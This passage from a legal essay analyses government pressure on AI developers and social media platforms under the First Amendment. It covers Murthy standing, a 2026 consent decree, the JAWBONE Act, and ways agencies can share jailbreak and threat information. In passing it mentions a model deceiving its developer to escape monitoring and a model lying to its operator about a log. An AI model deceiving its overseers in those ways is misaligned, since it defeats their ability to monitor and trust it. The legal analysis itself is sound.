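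Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Fifth Circuit had wrongly treated the government, the platforms and the plaintiffs each as a single block. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform then restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Most of the plaintiffs could not show this. The doctors complained partly about LinkedIn, but there was no evidence that the White House had ever contacted it. Hoft blamed the FBI's warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action against a post about Hunter Biden, but Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and Hoft's brother had written the post.

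Barrett also gave weight to the platforms' own reasons for acting. Facebook had removed false health claims since 2018, and it announced stricter Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. When officials flagged a post, platforms sometimes replied that it broke no rule.

Hines came closest. In 2021 the CDC warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of vaccine side effects, and about a year later Facebook restricted her account over an article on heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. But Facebook had already been limiting her pages since October 2020. Because she was asking for an injunction, she also had to show that officials were likely to cause her more harm. By the time she joined the case in August 2022, officials were sending the platforms few messages about Covid. Barrett accepted that Facebook might still be enforcing policies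 it had adopted under pressure, but thought an order against the officials would not help because Facebook could keep those policies.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had lost the chance to read other people's posts. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue whenever someone else was censored. To sue, a reader needs a specific connection to the speaker. Professors had such a connection when they challenged the government's refusal to give a visa to a foreigner they had invited to a conference.

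Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought Hines had proved enough to sue. A White House adviser had told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it," and President Joe Biden had accused platforms of "killing people." Facebook asked how to "get back to a good place" with the White House and soon tightened its rules. In 2019 the Court had let New York challenge a citizenship question on the census because the question would predictably discourage some noncitizens from responding. New York did not have to identify which households would not respond, and Alito saw no reason to demand more from Hines. Barrett answered that the census evidence clearly linked the question to lower response rates, while Facebook had begun restricting Hines before the White House got involved.

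Barrett was right about most of the plaintiffs, because the dates and platforms of the government's requests did not match those of the restrictions on their posts. Alito has the better argument about policies that remain in place after the pressure ends. Under the majority's reasoning, an official who quickly gets a company to change its rules and then stops calling is safer from an injunction than one who has to keep asking.

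### A settlement between allies

The decision ended the preliminary injunction but not the lawsuit. In November 2024 Judge Terry Doughty, of the federal trial court in western Louisiana, let the plaintiffs seek more evidence of standing. Donald Trump then returned to office and signed an executive order accusing the Biden administration of trampling free speech, so government lawyers were defending conduct that the president had condemned. Doughty paused the search for evidence. Two of the doctors left the case after taking jobs in agencies they had sued.

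The two sides signed a settlement in March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*. Judge Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10 Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, from threatening to punish five social media platforms unless they suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. The agencies may still share information and say that a post is wrong.

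The decree is narrow. Its ban appears under the heading "Permanent Injunction" but lasts only ten years. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, so AI developers get no protection from it. It also does not restrict the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced platforms. If an agency violates the decree, the plaintiffs must give it 15 business days to fix the problem. After that, the judge can do little more than order the agency to retract what it said.

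The government admitted nothing in the decree. The decree is weak evidence of what a court would have decided, because the Trump administration largely agreed with the plaintiffs' criticism of the Biden administration. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

### A developer, a user and a researcher

Suppose the official who calls about the hospital software threatens the developer's export licenses unless its model stops discussing a whole class of security flaws. The developer retrains the model, which now refuses to give even ordinary explanations that the First Amendment probably protects.

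The developer could easily establish standing. The official threatened it directly, and it has any emails she sent and knows how much the retraining cost. To get an injunction, it would have to show that the threat continues, and it could do so by pointing to licenses it will need next year.

A security tester who relied on the model would find it much harder to sue, because she would have to prove that the official's threat caused the model's refusal. Her injury would be more concrete than the *Murthy* plaintiffs' general interest in reading other people's posts, since she could name the exact question the model no longer answers.

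If a website had taken down one of her posts, she would know what was removed and when, and she might have a notice naming the rule she broke. Retraining usually gives users no such evidence. It adjusts a huge number of numerical settings inside the model, and a new version may combine changes made for many purposes, such as improving coding or reducing false statements. The model may also refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in the next. Even the developer's engineers may not know whether a refusal resulted from the training that followed the official's call or from unrelated safety training that made the model more cautious in general.

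If the old version were still available, the tester could put the same questions to the old and new versions hundreds of times. This might prove that the model had changed, but to find out why, she would need the developer's internal messages and training instructions. A plaintiff usually can't demand those until her case has survived a motion to dismiss. The developer could also reply that it was already training its models to refuse to help with attacks, much as Facebook was already restricting posts like Hines's.

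Even if she proved the cause, an order against the official would not restore the old answers. The developer would have to pay for more training to do that, and it might prefer to leave the model as it is.

A plaintiff would have an easier time challenging a filter, because it is separate from the model and the developer knows when it was switched on. Programmers whose harmless requests are blocked by Fable 5's new classifier can already cite Anthropic's public account of working on it with the government. They would still have to show that Anthropic would not have added the classifier on its own, and that the company would change or remove it if officials stopped pressing for it.

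The researcher whose account the developer closes is in a stronger position to sue, because a closed account resembles a deleted post. She knows when she lost access, and one email in which an official named her could connect the closure to the government. Without that email, she may only suspect that the government was involved. The developer could also say it closed her account because she had been testing jailbreaks, which may have violated its terms of use.

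Officials sometimes supply the proof themselves by talking publicly about their demands. Joshua Aaron created ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement. EFF, which represents him in a lawsuit against the government, says the US attorney general demanded in October 2025 that Apple remove the app, and that Apple did. *Jawboning stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, reports that a court ruled against Attorney General Pam Bondi in April 2026 over demands that platforms remove speech, and that she had bragged about those demands on Fox News. An official who phones an AI developer privately leaves much less evidence.

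### After the pressure has ended

Courts usually respond to unlawful pressure with an injunction, which is of little use once the pressure has stopped. Damages would be a better remedy then. Justice Barrett noted that if the *Murthy* plaintiffs had sought compensation, tracing their past injuries to officials would have been "the whole ball game," and they would not have needed to predict future ones.

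The statute that allows damages suits against state officials does not cover federal ones. The Supreme Court allowed a few kinds of damages suits against federal officials between 1971 and 1980 and has refused to allow new kinds since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent who he said had retaliated against him for complaining. A user harmed by a federal threat that has ended may therefore have no remedy, however good the evidence.

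Even state officials can often avoid paying damages by claiming qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier court decisions had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. Qualified immunity does not prevent an injunction.

This rule protected Maria Vullo, the New York insurance regulator, after the Supreme Court returned the NRA's case to the Second Circuit. In July 2025 the appeals court held that she was immune because, as of 2018, no precedent had clearly established that "regulatory action directed at the nonexpressive conduct of third parties" could be unconstitutional coercion or retaliation (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). The earlier cases had involved expressive businesses such as publishers, not insurers, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*.

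The NRA (2026) replied that on this logic, a governor who opposed abortion could have forced insurers to drop an abortion-rights group because of its advocacy and escaped liability. The objection is strong because the *Bantam Books* principle does not depend on whether the company in the middle sells novels or insurance. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026, so the NRA could not collect damages from Vullo despite its unanimous victory in 2024.

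A state official who presses a bank or a cloud company to drop an AI developer today would have a weaker defense, because officials have been on notice since *Vullo*. An official who threatens the developer itself could argue that no precedent clearly protected the answers she wanted removed, since judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. That argument would probably work if she wanted attack code removed. It should fail if she wanted the chatbot to stop criticizing the governor, because no reasonable official could think she was free to use state power that way.

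### When the demand is a subpoena

A subpoena is easier to challenge than a phone call because it is a written document with a date and a named sender. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. First Choice sued in federal court before any state court had ordered it to comply.

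On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously let First Choice's suit proceed. The subpoena had already injured First Choice by discouraging people from associating with it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Gorsuch wrote that such demands chill association even if only government officials will see the names (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid (The Dallas Express, *Supreme Court Sides With Christian Pregnancy Centers in Major Donor Privacy Case*, 2026).

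King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a "potentially powerful tool" for anyone who receives a subpoena or civil investigative demand that burdens speech or association. How much it helps an AI developer will depend on what information the state demands. A demand for the names of users who asked about abortion, or of researchers who reported jailbreaks in confidence, would closely resemble the demand for donors' identities in *First Choice*. The developer could argue that people will stop asking or reporting once they learn of the demand.

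A demand for the results of tests on hospital software would discourage far less speech. Andrew Bailey's request for documents on how chatbots came to rank Trump last falls somewhere between the two. The request named no donors or users, but a developer could argue that it was already making engineers wary of how their models discussed the president. The developer would need evidence of that effect, and could still lose even if it got into federal court early.

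### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to address several of these obstacles. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, broadcasters, online services and providers of AI systems into changing or removing protected speech. It defines coercion as taking, threatening or implying a harmful or unfavorable action. The definition omits promises of benefits, so an agency might not violate the act by offering a contract in exchange for a filter.

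Anyone harmed, including the developer, the security tester and the researcher, could sue for compensation, legal costs and an injunction, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. But the Supreme Court repeated in *Murthy* that states can't bring such suits against the federal government, so courts may have to decide whether Congress can change that rule. The Justice Department would defend employees who asked it to, and the government would pay any award against them unless they had acted in a "willful and wanton manner."

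The damages provision would probably help users most, because someone seeking compensation for a past injury doesn't have to show that another is likely. If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence, and 30 more for good reason. The security tester could use that time to ask for the official's messages to the developer. She would still have to prove that the messages caused her loss, since Congress cannot waive the Constitution's standing requirement.

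For AI systems, the bill covers adding, altering or removing information that a system generates, and limiting a person's interaction with the system. This probably includes retraining a model to refuse questions, and closing the researcher's account. It less clearly includes delaying a new model, because the bill expressly protects broadcasts still in production but has no similar language for unreleased AI systems. A coercive version of the GPT-5.6 request might therefore fall outside the bill. Because the bill protects only "lawful expression protected by the First Amendment," judges would still have to decide which output qualifies. An official could not claim immunity just because she believed the output was unprotected.

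There are three exceptions, and the government would have to prove that one applied:

- lawful investigations and enforcement that do not violate the First Amendment
- actions authorized by a warrant
- instructions about an agency's own official use of a system

The bill has no general exception for national security. If a security agency warned a developer about attacks on hospitals but was not enforcing a law, it would have to show that its warning was not coercive. Several factors in the bill would help it do so, such as the official having provided useful facts and stated that the message had no legal force. The exception for enforcement might cover an order like the one against Fable 5, but only if the order was lawful.

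Agencies would also have to log their communications with these companies about expression, leaving out classified information, and the White House science office would publish summaries. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, values these records because people could check whether officials had targeted their speech. He also welcomes the right to sue over a failed attempt at coercion. Wyden argues mainly that users "can't count on those companies" to resist pressure, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the bill and reports in *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* that the ACLU and FIRE have endorsed it too.

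Mike Masnick of Techdirt also thinks the bill is fairly good, mainly because it targets coercion and leaves persuasion alone. But he expects that letting plaintiffs search for evidence early will help "any crackpot" who believes the government censored him, and he thinks the logging rules could be burdensome. He also notes that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had plenty of access to government records and still lost. That is a fair reason to doubt that the bill would help many suits, but the security tester's problem is different because she may have no records at all.

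EFF supports Cruz and Wyden's bill but warns that lawmakers would chill useful exchanges if they treated all contact between officials and companies as unconstitutional. An earlier bill from Senator Rand Paul came much closer to doing that. Roll Call quotes its ban on any official "request that a provider take any action to censor speech," which might have made even a polite request for the hospital filter illegal. Cruz and Wyden's bill would leave that request lawful.

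The bill was in committee in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *JAWBONE Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

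## Ways of sharing threat information that would survive a lawsuit

Whatever Congress does with that bill, an agency that discovers the hospital jailbreak has to choose how to tell the developer. It could publish a warning, contact the company's security team, use an existing testing or threat-sharing program, or send a tip about a particular user. A few laws also require developers to report dangers themselves. Some of these channels are much easier to defend in court than others, and the easiest to defend aren't always the slowest.

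### Public advisories

A public advisory lets an agency describe a danger to everyone at once. In 2024, the FBI issued *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* with a US military cyber unit and Dutch and Canadian agencies. The advisory warned social media companies about software that Russian operatives were using for covert influence campaigns, and its label allowed readers to share it freely. A similar advisory about AI could tell hospitals which systems to fix and describe the kind of request that gets models to write attacks on hospital software, without printing the prompts.

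An agency needs no special statute to publish an advisory, because it is only speaking for the government on a matter within its responsibilities. Developers can ignore the advisory. Because the text is public, officials are also less able to slip in a demand they would not want to defend.

A threat can be unlawful even when it is made publicly. In 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, complained on a podcast about something the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel had said. He reminded broadcasters that they held licenses from his agency and told them, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Volokh thinks these statements may have been an unconstitutional threat of retaliation. A public advisory is therefore most open to challenge when it singles out one developer and comes from a department that licenses that developer. Public advisories also have a practical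 drawback, since attackers can read them too.

### Private notice of a weakness

Security researchers have long reported dangerous flaws through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

An agency could treat a jailbreak the same way. It would send the developer the prompts, the model's answers, the technique's success rate, and the name of an engineer to call. The developer could install a filter, retrain the model, or write back that the testers had misunderstood the result. Legally, this message is equivalent to the bare finding among the five sample letters, and it is about as safe as a private message from the government can be.

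*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a possible channel for such notices. It gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The law firm Alston & Bird called it a notable step toward coordinated vulnerability management.

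The clearinghouse clearly covers the flaw in the hospital's software. It may not cover the jailbreak, because the order refers only to software vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak often has no single defect to patch. A developer may block one prompt and find that a reworded version still works.

The publication date is the weakest part of this channel, because if an agency plans to announce the jailbreak in 90 days, the developer may feel pressure to act before then. Sheriff Dart's staff similarly used his press conference as a threat. An agency can avoid this by setting the date and content of its announcement under a rule that applies to every developer. It can postpone the announcement if a fix takes longer, but it shouldn't offer a more favorable one to a company that does what the agency wants.

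Officials should also avoid treating a lack of reply as agreement, because an AI developer that hasn't answered by the next morning may still be testing the prompts. The commission that wrote to 7-Eleven about pornography in 1986 warned that it would take a failure to respond "as an indication of no objection." The court in Washington still found no threat in the letter, but the line added pressure without giving the stores any useful information.

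### Testing before release

CAISI, the government's testing center for AI models, can find a jailbreak in a model before the public can use it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. The Biden administration began this testing, following the example of AI safety institutes in Europe. The legal basis for the testing is the developer's consent. A company can refuse to sign, and CAISI has no statutory power to stop it from releasing a model that did badly on the tests.

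The June executive order added a second program. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the program.

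It isn't clear how much of the program is running. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described extensive conversations with developers but did not say which, if any, had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had told companies that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

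The word "voluntary" protects developers less than they might think. The order prevents officials from reading its section on testing as permission to create a licensing system, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a license for Fable 5. A White House official therefore overstated the order's reach in July by telling Axios that it bars mandatory licensing. The order also ends with a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it in court. If officials threatened a developer to make it wait, the company would have to sue under the First Amendment or a statute, and could use the order only as evidence that the officials had ignored the president's instructions.

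The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted the extensive review process it sets up. Steptoe, another firm, noted that participation comes with incentives. Useful test results are a harmless incentive, but preference for a government contract is riskier because, on Lakier's reading of *Vullo*, a promised benefit can be coercive if officials use it to get speech suppressed.

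The testing programs are most vulnerable in court because the testers work closely with people who have power over the developer. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues export licenses. The NSA decides which models need scrutiny and is also a customer. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said, "and we're going to take advantage of that." A developer might reasonably wonder whether refusing to sell to the NSA would affect the agency's opinion of its next model. The argument over whether officials "cleared" the first GPT-5.6 customers shows that a voluntary review can easily start to look like an approval.

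A fixed end date for testing would help. If the developer is free to release the model after 30 days whatever the testers think, they can't delay it by withholding approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a similar proposed law, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The institute pointed out that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. This is a fair safety objection, but the same weakness would help in court, because testers who can't delay a release have little power to coerce a developer.

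What CAISI tests for matters too. Volokh told senators that a proposal to stop CAISI from curtailing speech in the name of addressing harms was promising. CAISI could easily follow such a rule while testing for hacking and weapons, but it would find it much harder to defend a test of whether a chatbot was too critical of the police.

Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves." Such an accord carries little risk of state action as long as the companies' own boards make the decisions, but it doesn't give an agency a way to report an urgent jailbreak outside business hours.

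### Sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers one kind of threat information. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also requires federal agencies to set up procedures for sending such information to companies.

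Several of the law's terms deal directly with coercion. An agency can't demand information from a company or make a contract depend on whether the company shares it, and a company isn't liable for choosing not to participate. Governments generally can't use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, so a developer that reports an attack has some assurance that its regulator won't use the report against it.

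The law was in force in early December 2026. It had expired at the end of September 2025, but Congress revived it through a series of short extensions, with lapses in between. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) gives the latest expiry date as December 11, 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on December 8 the House introduced a stopgap bill that would extend the law again and fund the government until March 19.

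Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing platforms to restrict speech. His concern is serious, but it is odd that a dispute about government pressure has kept Congress from securing a law under which companies share information voluntarily.

Even a permanent law might not cover much model behavior. It defines a threat as something that endangers the security of a computer system or its data. The attack program that the model wrote and the flaw in the hospital's software both fit this definition, but it is doubtful that a jailbreak prompt does. The law covers methods of defeating a "security control," but it is aimed at controls that keep intruders out of a system, while a model's filter stops the system from helping its own user. The definition also excludes acts that only break a consumer's terms of service, and anything the First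 Amendment protects. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus or lies to its operator about a log, the law probably doesn't apply.

Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. His argument is strong for attack tools and stolen credentials but much weaker for a model's dangerous answers. A developer that wrongly assumes the definitions cover those answers could lose its immunity if a user sues over a chat it shared. The law also requires companies to remove personal details that they know aren't directly related to the threat, so a developer can't simply forward whole conversations.

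### Tips about named misuse

Sometimes the government knows who is misusing a model. The best-developed American rules for passing on this kind of tip come from the FBI's efforts to tell social media platforms about foreign governments' fake accounts.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) reports that after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, platforms told the FBI that its classified briefings were impractical because few of their employees had security clearances. In 2018 the FBI began to give them unclassified details instead, such as account names and internet addresses, with "no strings attached." The platforms checked whether the accounts broke their own rules. If the FBI wanted to know more about an account, it got a court order.

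In 2020, two Iranians posted a video threatening American voters and made it look like the work of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The FBI gave a platform technical details to help identify the video, and the platform found it and took it down. The constitutional question was easy because the First Amendment didn't protect foreigners operating from abroad.

The FBI did all of this without a specific written policy until February 2024. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Malign Influence* sets out the main rules the FBI then adopted. Officials may share account activity only if "specific, credible, and articulable facts" give them high confidence that a foreign actor is covertly behind it. They should make clear that they aren't asking for any action, that the platform has no obligation to act, and that the department won't punish it for its decision. Platforms can decline to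 attend meetings, and FBI staff may not use those meetings to suggest that a platform act on content.

These rules would work well for a tip about an AI model. The FBI could tell a developer that a ransomware gang controls four accounts and explain how it knows. The developer could review the accounts for its own reasons and close them, keep watching them or conclude that the FBI had the wrong people. An investigator who wanted the chats would ask a judge for them, which would also reduce the risk that a court treats the developer as the government's agent.

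FIRE (2024) thought the department's procedures looked like a step in the right direction. A conservative critic's article in The Daily Signal, *Is FBI Still Colluding With Big Tech to Interfere in Our Elections?*, concluded that "not much has changed." The critic is right that a written promise doesn't reduce the FBI's power. But the new rules made a real change by forbidding the bureau's requests to take material down, which the Fifth Circuit had objected to. The procedures are now more useful as a template than as a working channel, because in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that ran them.

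Tips about subjects are harder to defend than tips about people. FBI officials told the inspector general that they tracked foreign actors, not content, but the inspector general found that they also shared themes. On October 13, 2020, the bureau sent ten documents to six companies. Seven concerned Iranian actors, and the material included hashtags that the FBI expected those actors to use. Another concerned expected Russian activity around the publication of a book. Americans could use the same hashtags or discuss the same book. If the FBI warned a developer that foreign hackers were asking about insulin pumps, the developer might block questions about the pumps from everyone, including people who wear them.

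### Duties set by statute

A legislature can also require developers to share information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

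The hospital jailbreak would probably not be reportable under SB 53. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the law's definition of "catastrophic" is limited to risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Information under the law also goes only from developers to the state, so an agency that found the jailbreak would still have to contact the developer itself.

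The most likely constitutional challenge to a reporting law is that it compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, because it thought this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report that somebody stole a model is much easier to defend, because the report is a plain statement of fact. SB 53's requirement that developers publish their safety plans is somewhat harder to defend, because a plan reflects the company's opinions about which dangers matter.

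Dario Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests airplane designs and can ground planes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would let the government stop or discourage the release of any model that carried a serious risk of catastrophe. The law would cover only large developers and four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates AI research. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

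*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It would also let the government block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic, and Congress has not enacted them.

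An agency that issued a blocking order under such a law would be acting openly, and the developer could ask a judge whether the order fit the statute, so the order wouldn't be jawboning. The main constitutional danger is prior restraint. An aircraft maker has no free speech claim when the FAA grounds its planes, but a developer and its users would raise one. Congress could make the law more likely to survive a challenge by limiting blocking orders to models with dangerous abilities that testers can measure, and by requiring the prompt court review that *Freedman* required for film censorship.

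A law that lets an agency block a model's release could also make the agency's informal warnings riskier, because the developer will read every email from it with that power in mind, as the insurers in *Vullo* did. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits. A blocking law should therefore require the agency to state in each message whether it is using its legal power, and to keep the staff who give technical advice out of blocking decisions.

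### What makes a channel safer

The better channels have several features in common, and each one helps with a particular legal test.

Including the evidence in a warning helps most with state action. Under *Blum*, a company's decision is not state action if the company makes its own judgment, and a developer can hardly judge for itself without seeing the prompts or an explanation of why the FBI suspects an account. One platform told the inspector general that the FBI's information had built trust because it was "credible, actionable, and specific." Evidence also makes an official's stated reason more believable. The reason Andrew Bailey gave in his letter about presidential rankings looked like a pretext partly because the evidence of deception he offered was a list of Trump's achievements.

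An agency should never ask a developer to change the opinions its model expresses, because courts are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination. A plaintiff would have much less to challenge if the agency shared information only about working attacks or stolen accounts.

An explicit right to decline addresses the central question in *Vullo*, whether a reasonable recipient would perceive a threat. It also helps defend against a claim of significant encouragement, because the court in *O'Handley* relied largely on Twitter's freedom to reject California's reports. The right has to be real, and a judge may doubt that it is if no developer has ever declined.

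It also helps if the sender can't affect the recipient's licenses or contracts. In 1980 a New York City welfare official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on public assistance, calling their cooperation "a genuine public service." The Second Circuit saw only a sincere appeal, but Volokh asks how the case might have looked if the writer had been a sheriff. He compares the problem to one in labor law. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court told judges to consider workers' economic dependence on their employer when deciding whether the employer's remarks about a union were threatening. A developer that needs export licenses depends on the Commerce Department much as workers depend on an employer.

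Written records preserve the official's exact words and tone, which two people will remember differently after a tense call. A plaintiff also needs them for standing, because *Murthy* requires her to connect a particular official's message to a particular restriction. Records also let honest officials prove that they only passed on facts.

A user can't sue over a message she has never heard of, so agencies should publish what they sent once the danger has passed, leaving out details an attacker could use. Finally, someone outside the agency should review the messages, since the lack of review by a judge was the main objection in *Bantam Books*. An inspector general can't replace a court, but can catch officials who began by reporting ransomware gangs and have moved on to political arguments.

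### The case against careful channels

Adding a disclaimer to a threat doesn't make it constitutional. CISA used to tell platforms that it would take no action toward them, "favorable or unfavorable," for ignoring its information. Volokh thinks this did little good, because CISA had no regulatory power over the platforms. The platforms were worried about what the rest of the government might do. The Justice Department's disclaimer is worth more, since the department can prosecute companies and bring antitrust cases, but it still can't make promises on behalf of the Commerce Department or the president. A disclaimer is useful evidence when everything else the government says and does is consistent with it. If an official adds one to an email and then mentions export licenses on the phone, a judge should give it very little weight.

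Keeping advisers apart from licensing officials could also slow an urgent response if every warning needed a lawyer's approval. But only requests and penalties need careful handling, so the government can share facts immediately. An intelligence agency placed staff inside the FBI to help edit secret reports into versions that agents could share with platforms, and agents found that this sped up the process. A similar arrangement could get an NSA finding to CISA within hours.

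Staffing is a bigger obstacle. CISA is a good sender because it doesn't license or fine AI developers, but Daniel told Roll Call that it has been issuing fewer alerts and blamed cuts to its staff and funding. If CISA doesn't have the staff to send a warning, the warning will come from an agency with more power over the company.

Volokh suggests that a standing program of government requests may be more suspect than an occasional call. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit distinguished between airport screeners who tell the police about drugs or cash they happen to notice and screeners who report them under an established policy that rewards them for it. The court objected to the policy because it turned a safety search into a general search for evidence of crime. By analogy, a permanent office that asks developers to block things might be unconstitutional even if each request would be constitutional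 on its own.

Volokh stresses that the analogy is imperfect, partly because those cases concern searches by government employees. The analogy is still a good reason to build the program around facts. An office that sends out a thousand removal requests a year is probably systematically encouraging people to suppress speech, but sending out the same number of working jailbreaks doesn't do that.

Secrecy is a harder problem because the NSA's tests under the June order are classified, so a developer may learn that its model crossed the threshold without being able to check how. Even the FBI's procedures for protecting free speech were marked to keep them from the public until the inspector general recommended telling people about them. Just Security reported that the department agreed to post a detailed summary.

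The inspector general's work shows that an outsider can review secret exchanges later. His office looked at the documents from 29 meetings that the FBI held with 13 companies in the three months before the 2020 election. But it relied on the FBI for all the records, and it did not examine what people said in the meetings beyond what the documents captured. This kind of review can find a bad policy, but it will often miss a spoken threat. Where a developer can't see the evidence, the agency should let a few of the company's employees get clearances, and it should be slower to ask for anything drastic.

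The strongest objection is that officials should rely on a clear law instead of voluntary requests. A statute sets out what the government can demand, applies to all developers and lets the loser appeal. A request does none of this, and a company may agree to it for reasons unrelated to safety. The objection is right about decisions to hold back or withdraw a model, because they affect millions of people who take no part in the discussion, but wrong about ordinary warnings. A law that allowed an engineer to report a jailbreak only through a formal order would be slower and more coercive than a phone call.

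### Ranking the channels

The table runs from the lowest legal risk to the highest, assuming officials follow the channel's rules. It covers SB 53 and a federal blocking law separately because they raise different problems.

| Channel | Legal risk | Speed | What the developer may refuse | Weakest point in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Very low | Days or weeks | Everything | A licensing official who singles out one company |
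| Private notice of a weakness | Low | Hours | Any fix | A publication date used as a threat |
| Sharing under the 2015 law | Low for attack data, uncertain for model behavior | Minutes to days | Taking part | Narrow definitions and repeated lapses |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Low to moderate | 24 hours or 15 days | Nothing, though it can sue | Compelled speech |
| Tips about named users | Moderate | Hours or days | Any action against the account | The FBI's power, and drift from people to subjects |
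| Voluntary testing before release | Moderate, or high if release depends on approval | Up to 30 days | Taking part, and advice about release | Testers close to licensing and purchasing |
| Federal power to block a model | High unless a court reviews it quickly | Days or weeks | Nothing, though it can sue | Prior restraint |

An agency can use several of these channels for the same danger. In the hospital case, it could send the prompts and attack code to the developer within an hour. CISA could give hospitals the technical details of the flaw that day, and the FBI could separately identify any accounts it had linked to a criminal gang. Once the hospitals had patched their software, the agency could publish an advisory and a record of what it had told the developer. Officials would need to ask the company to withdraw the model only if those steps failed, and by then they would have the evidence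 to explain why.

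## What legal uncertainty does to cooperation on safety

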